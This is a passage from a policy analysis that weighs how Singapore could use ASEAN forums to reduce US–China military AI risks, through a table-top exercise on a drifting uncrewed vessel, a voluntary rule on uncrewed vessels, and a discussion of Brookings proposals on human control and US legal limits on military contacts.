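The ASEAN Regional Forum is more flexible about this. The forum's *List of ARF Track I Activities for the Inter-Sessional Year 2025-2026* (2025) includes a seminar on marine debris with Thailand, China and the United States as joint chairs. The seminar was carried over from the previous year, so even an event on this topic can take time to organise. Singapore could propose a seminar on drifting uncrewed vessels with the same arrangement, though every participant in the forum would have to consent.

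### An exercise about a machine that will not answer

In a table-top exercise, officers talk through an invented crisis while an organiser feeds them news. Singapore is used to the format. According to Indiplomacy, it announced a table-top exercise on chemical, biological and radiological threats for ASEAN and Japan in 2026.

An exercise on AI might begin with a fictional navy losing its link to an uncrewed survey vessel at 2 a.m. The vessel turns towards another country's frigate. The navy doesn't know whether a software fault or jamming is the cause, and the frigate's captain has twelve minutes to decide whether to fire. The organiser would give each team only the information it could get from its own sensors and phone calls. Afterwards, the teams would compare what they had assumed about each other and how long it had taken anyone to call.

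The delay is likely to be the most instructive part. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that junior Chinese officers cannot take the initiative with Americans, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Freeman among experts who doubt that the existing US–China military hotline is useful.

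If Freeman is right, a new hotline won't help much, but a message that Beijing has approved in advance might. It could give the vessel's position and course, and state that the owner has lost contact and is investigating. A duty officer could send this without admitting fault or explaining the software. An exercise would show whether those facts are enough to stop a frightened captain from firing, and the organisers could then revise the message and rerun the exercise.

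Singapore could run the exercise as a national event without waiting for a working group, and invite whichever countries are interested, as it did with GUIDE. The event would lack ASEAN's endorsement and would be pointless if the United States and China both declined, but no other government could block it.

### A rule that ASEAN adopts first

Singapore could introduce a voluntary rule on uncrewed vessels the way it introduced the air-encounter guidelines as chair in 2018. ASEAN's ministers adopted those guidelines before presenting them to the eight partners.

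ASEAN's procedures would make it hard to finish in one year. The ministers aim to put an initiative into practice among their own members before they extend it to partners. The chair announces the invitation at the ADMM-Plus, but officials don't discuss the partners' comments until the next year's meetings, which Thailand should chair because it is next in the alphabet. Singapore can save some time by including the later extension in its original proposal, because the ministers then needn't approve it separately.

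A realistic result for 2027 is a text that ASEAN has adopted and that the United States and China have not rejected. Their agreement in principle would be better. A rule would add little if crews didn't use it, so the exercise could help by testing the draft before the ministers see it.

### Which of the Brookings proposals would fit

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out American and Chinese views of what the two countries should do. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

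Sisson wants only humans to have authority to *initiate* AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Because it specifies the decision and the targets, the proposal is more precise than most pledges of human control. It does not appear to specify how much software could do once a person had started the attack. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

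The definition would suit the cyber group best. Jiang fears that the two countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of autonomy, and an agreed definition may be too much to expect at first. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has already used a more modest method. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American participants define their terms, and the Chinese experts prepared a parallel glossary. Officers from each side in the cyber group could likewise write their own definition of "human control", and perhaps apply it to five or six sample decisions, such as choosing a route or firing at a boat. They would then know where they disagree, which the two presidents' public statements don't make clear.

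The infrastructure proposal would also interest ASEAN's members, whose banks and ports could suffer if an automated cyberattack spread. In a closed discussion, they could tell the US and China which civilian systems they want kept off limits, but they could not enforce a prohibition. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes the US–China dialogue will define "red lines" for AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes even that as too ambitious for the next phase, so participants in a nineteen-member forum should presumably expect a more modest result.

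The hotline should stay bilateral. China's foreign ministry has confirmed the incident channel that the White House announced in September, as China Daily reported in October. Another line would only make a duty officer choose between them. The table-top exercise could help both militaries work out what to send through the existing channel, especially in the case Jiang finds most worrying. In that case, one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack.

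### Why nuclear command should stay out

The proposals on nuclear weapons belong in direct US–China talks. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the American system includes facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people, and that it relies on networks on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. An official who explained where AI fits into that system would also reveal what an enemy might attack or deceive.

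Two rivals might still trade some of this information, because each would learn something in return. In the ADMM-Plus, however, the United States would also be telling Russia and India, and fifteen of the nineteen countries have nothing comparable to offer because they have no nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) makes the better suggestion that American and Chinese experts work out in concrete terms what the Lima commitment on nuclear decisions requires.

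CNAS also wants the bilateral talks to include conventional weapons. The forums could contribute to that discussion if they avoid classified capabilities. A navy can promise that its drone will turn away from a ship without revealing how the drone recognises one. Officers could also start by discussing accidents that are already public. Kyle Chan recommends this kind of "selective sharing" for the official dialogue, starting with limited information and adding more as the talks go on.

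### An American law from 1999

Any format that includes both American and Chinese officers has to comply with a US law. In the defence authorisation act of October 1999, Congress forbade the defence secretary to authorise contact with China's armed forces if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, experiments in joint warfare and "other advanced capabilities". Military AI could fall under several of them. The law covers any contact between the two militaries, including at an ASEAN venue. It does not apply to the Treasury officials who have led the SI Dialogue, so including officers in talks on AI would add a legal problem.

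The law is less restrictive than it sounds. It restricts inappropriate exposure, but the defence secretary decides what counts as inappropriate. It also exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises, which is one reason American and Chinese troops can practise disaster relief together. An exercise with fictional software would reveal no American capability, and recovering a drifting vessel is at least close to rescue work. However, Pentagon lawyers would want to see the scenario well in advance, and an American officer might have to refuse a reasonable follow-up question.

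Congress could also tighten the rules. In 2018 it barred China from RIMPAC, a large US-led naval exercise in the Pacific, unless Beijing met conditions that included halting land reclamation in the South China Sea. A well-publicised exercise on AI might provoke a similar reaction, which is a good reason to choose a name that attracts little attention.

### Suspicion, staff and talk

Chinese officials have reasons to distrust an AI agenda that looks American. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes, for example, that Washington writes of "winning the AI race" against China while restricting Chinese firms' access to technology. Hegseth's proposed framework adds to Singapore's difficulty, because a drone proposal presented alongside it would look like part of an American package.

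Singapore should therefore keep the two apart and let another ASEAN member present the text on uncrewed vessels, preferably one that also buys Chinese weapons, such as Thailand. Thailand's foreign ministry told Cepeda that the American framework must not worsen strategic competition, so Beijing could hardly accuse it of speaking for Washington. A wider discussion also has some Chinese support. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang argues that official and unofficial dialogues should include the views of developing countries. This would not bring a minister who had decided to stay away, but it might persuade Beijing to send a competent officer.

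ASEAN is also short of specialists. Its officials already worry about the number of meetings, and a small defence ministry may have nobody who can judge a claim about steering software. The rules allow a working group's co-chairs to bring in civilian agencies, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, which helps a little. For example, the International Maritime Organization could explain its code for autonomous cargo ships. Using outside experts is risky, however, because whoever supplies them will shape the discussion. Writing a rule about distance and radio calls also takes sailors' expertise more than programmers'.

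The last objection is that all this would substitute for action. Asian Confluence's *ADMM-Plus on Counter Terrorism* notes that critics already call the ASEAN Regional Forum a "talking shop", but credits the ADMM-Plus with more tangible work. Washington and Beijing could cite an ASEAN seminar on military AI as a reason to leave their defence ministries out of the SI Dialogue, where those ministries are needed more.

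Singapore can't prevent that, but it can avoid contributing to it. It could announce that the exercise will end with a one-page draft of the first message a navy should send about a runaway drone, and then publish the page even if some governments dislike it. If the American and Chinese players lack the authority even to comment on the draft, Singapore would do better to spend its 2028 funding on something else.
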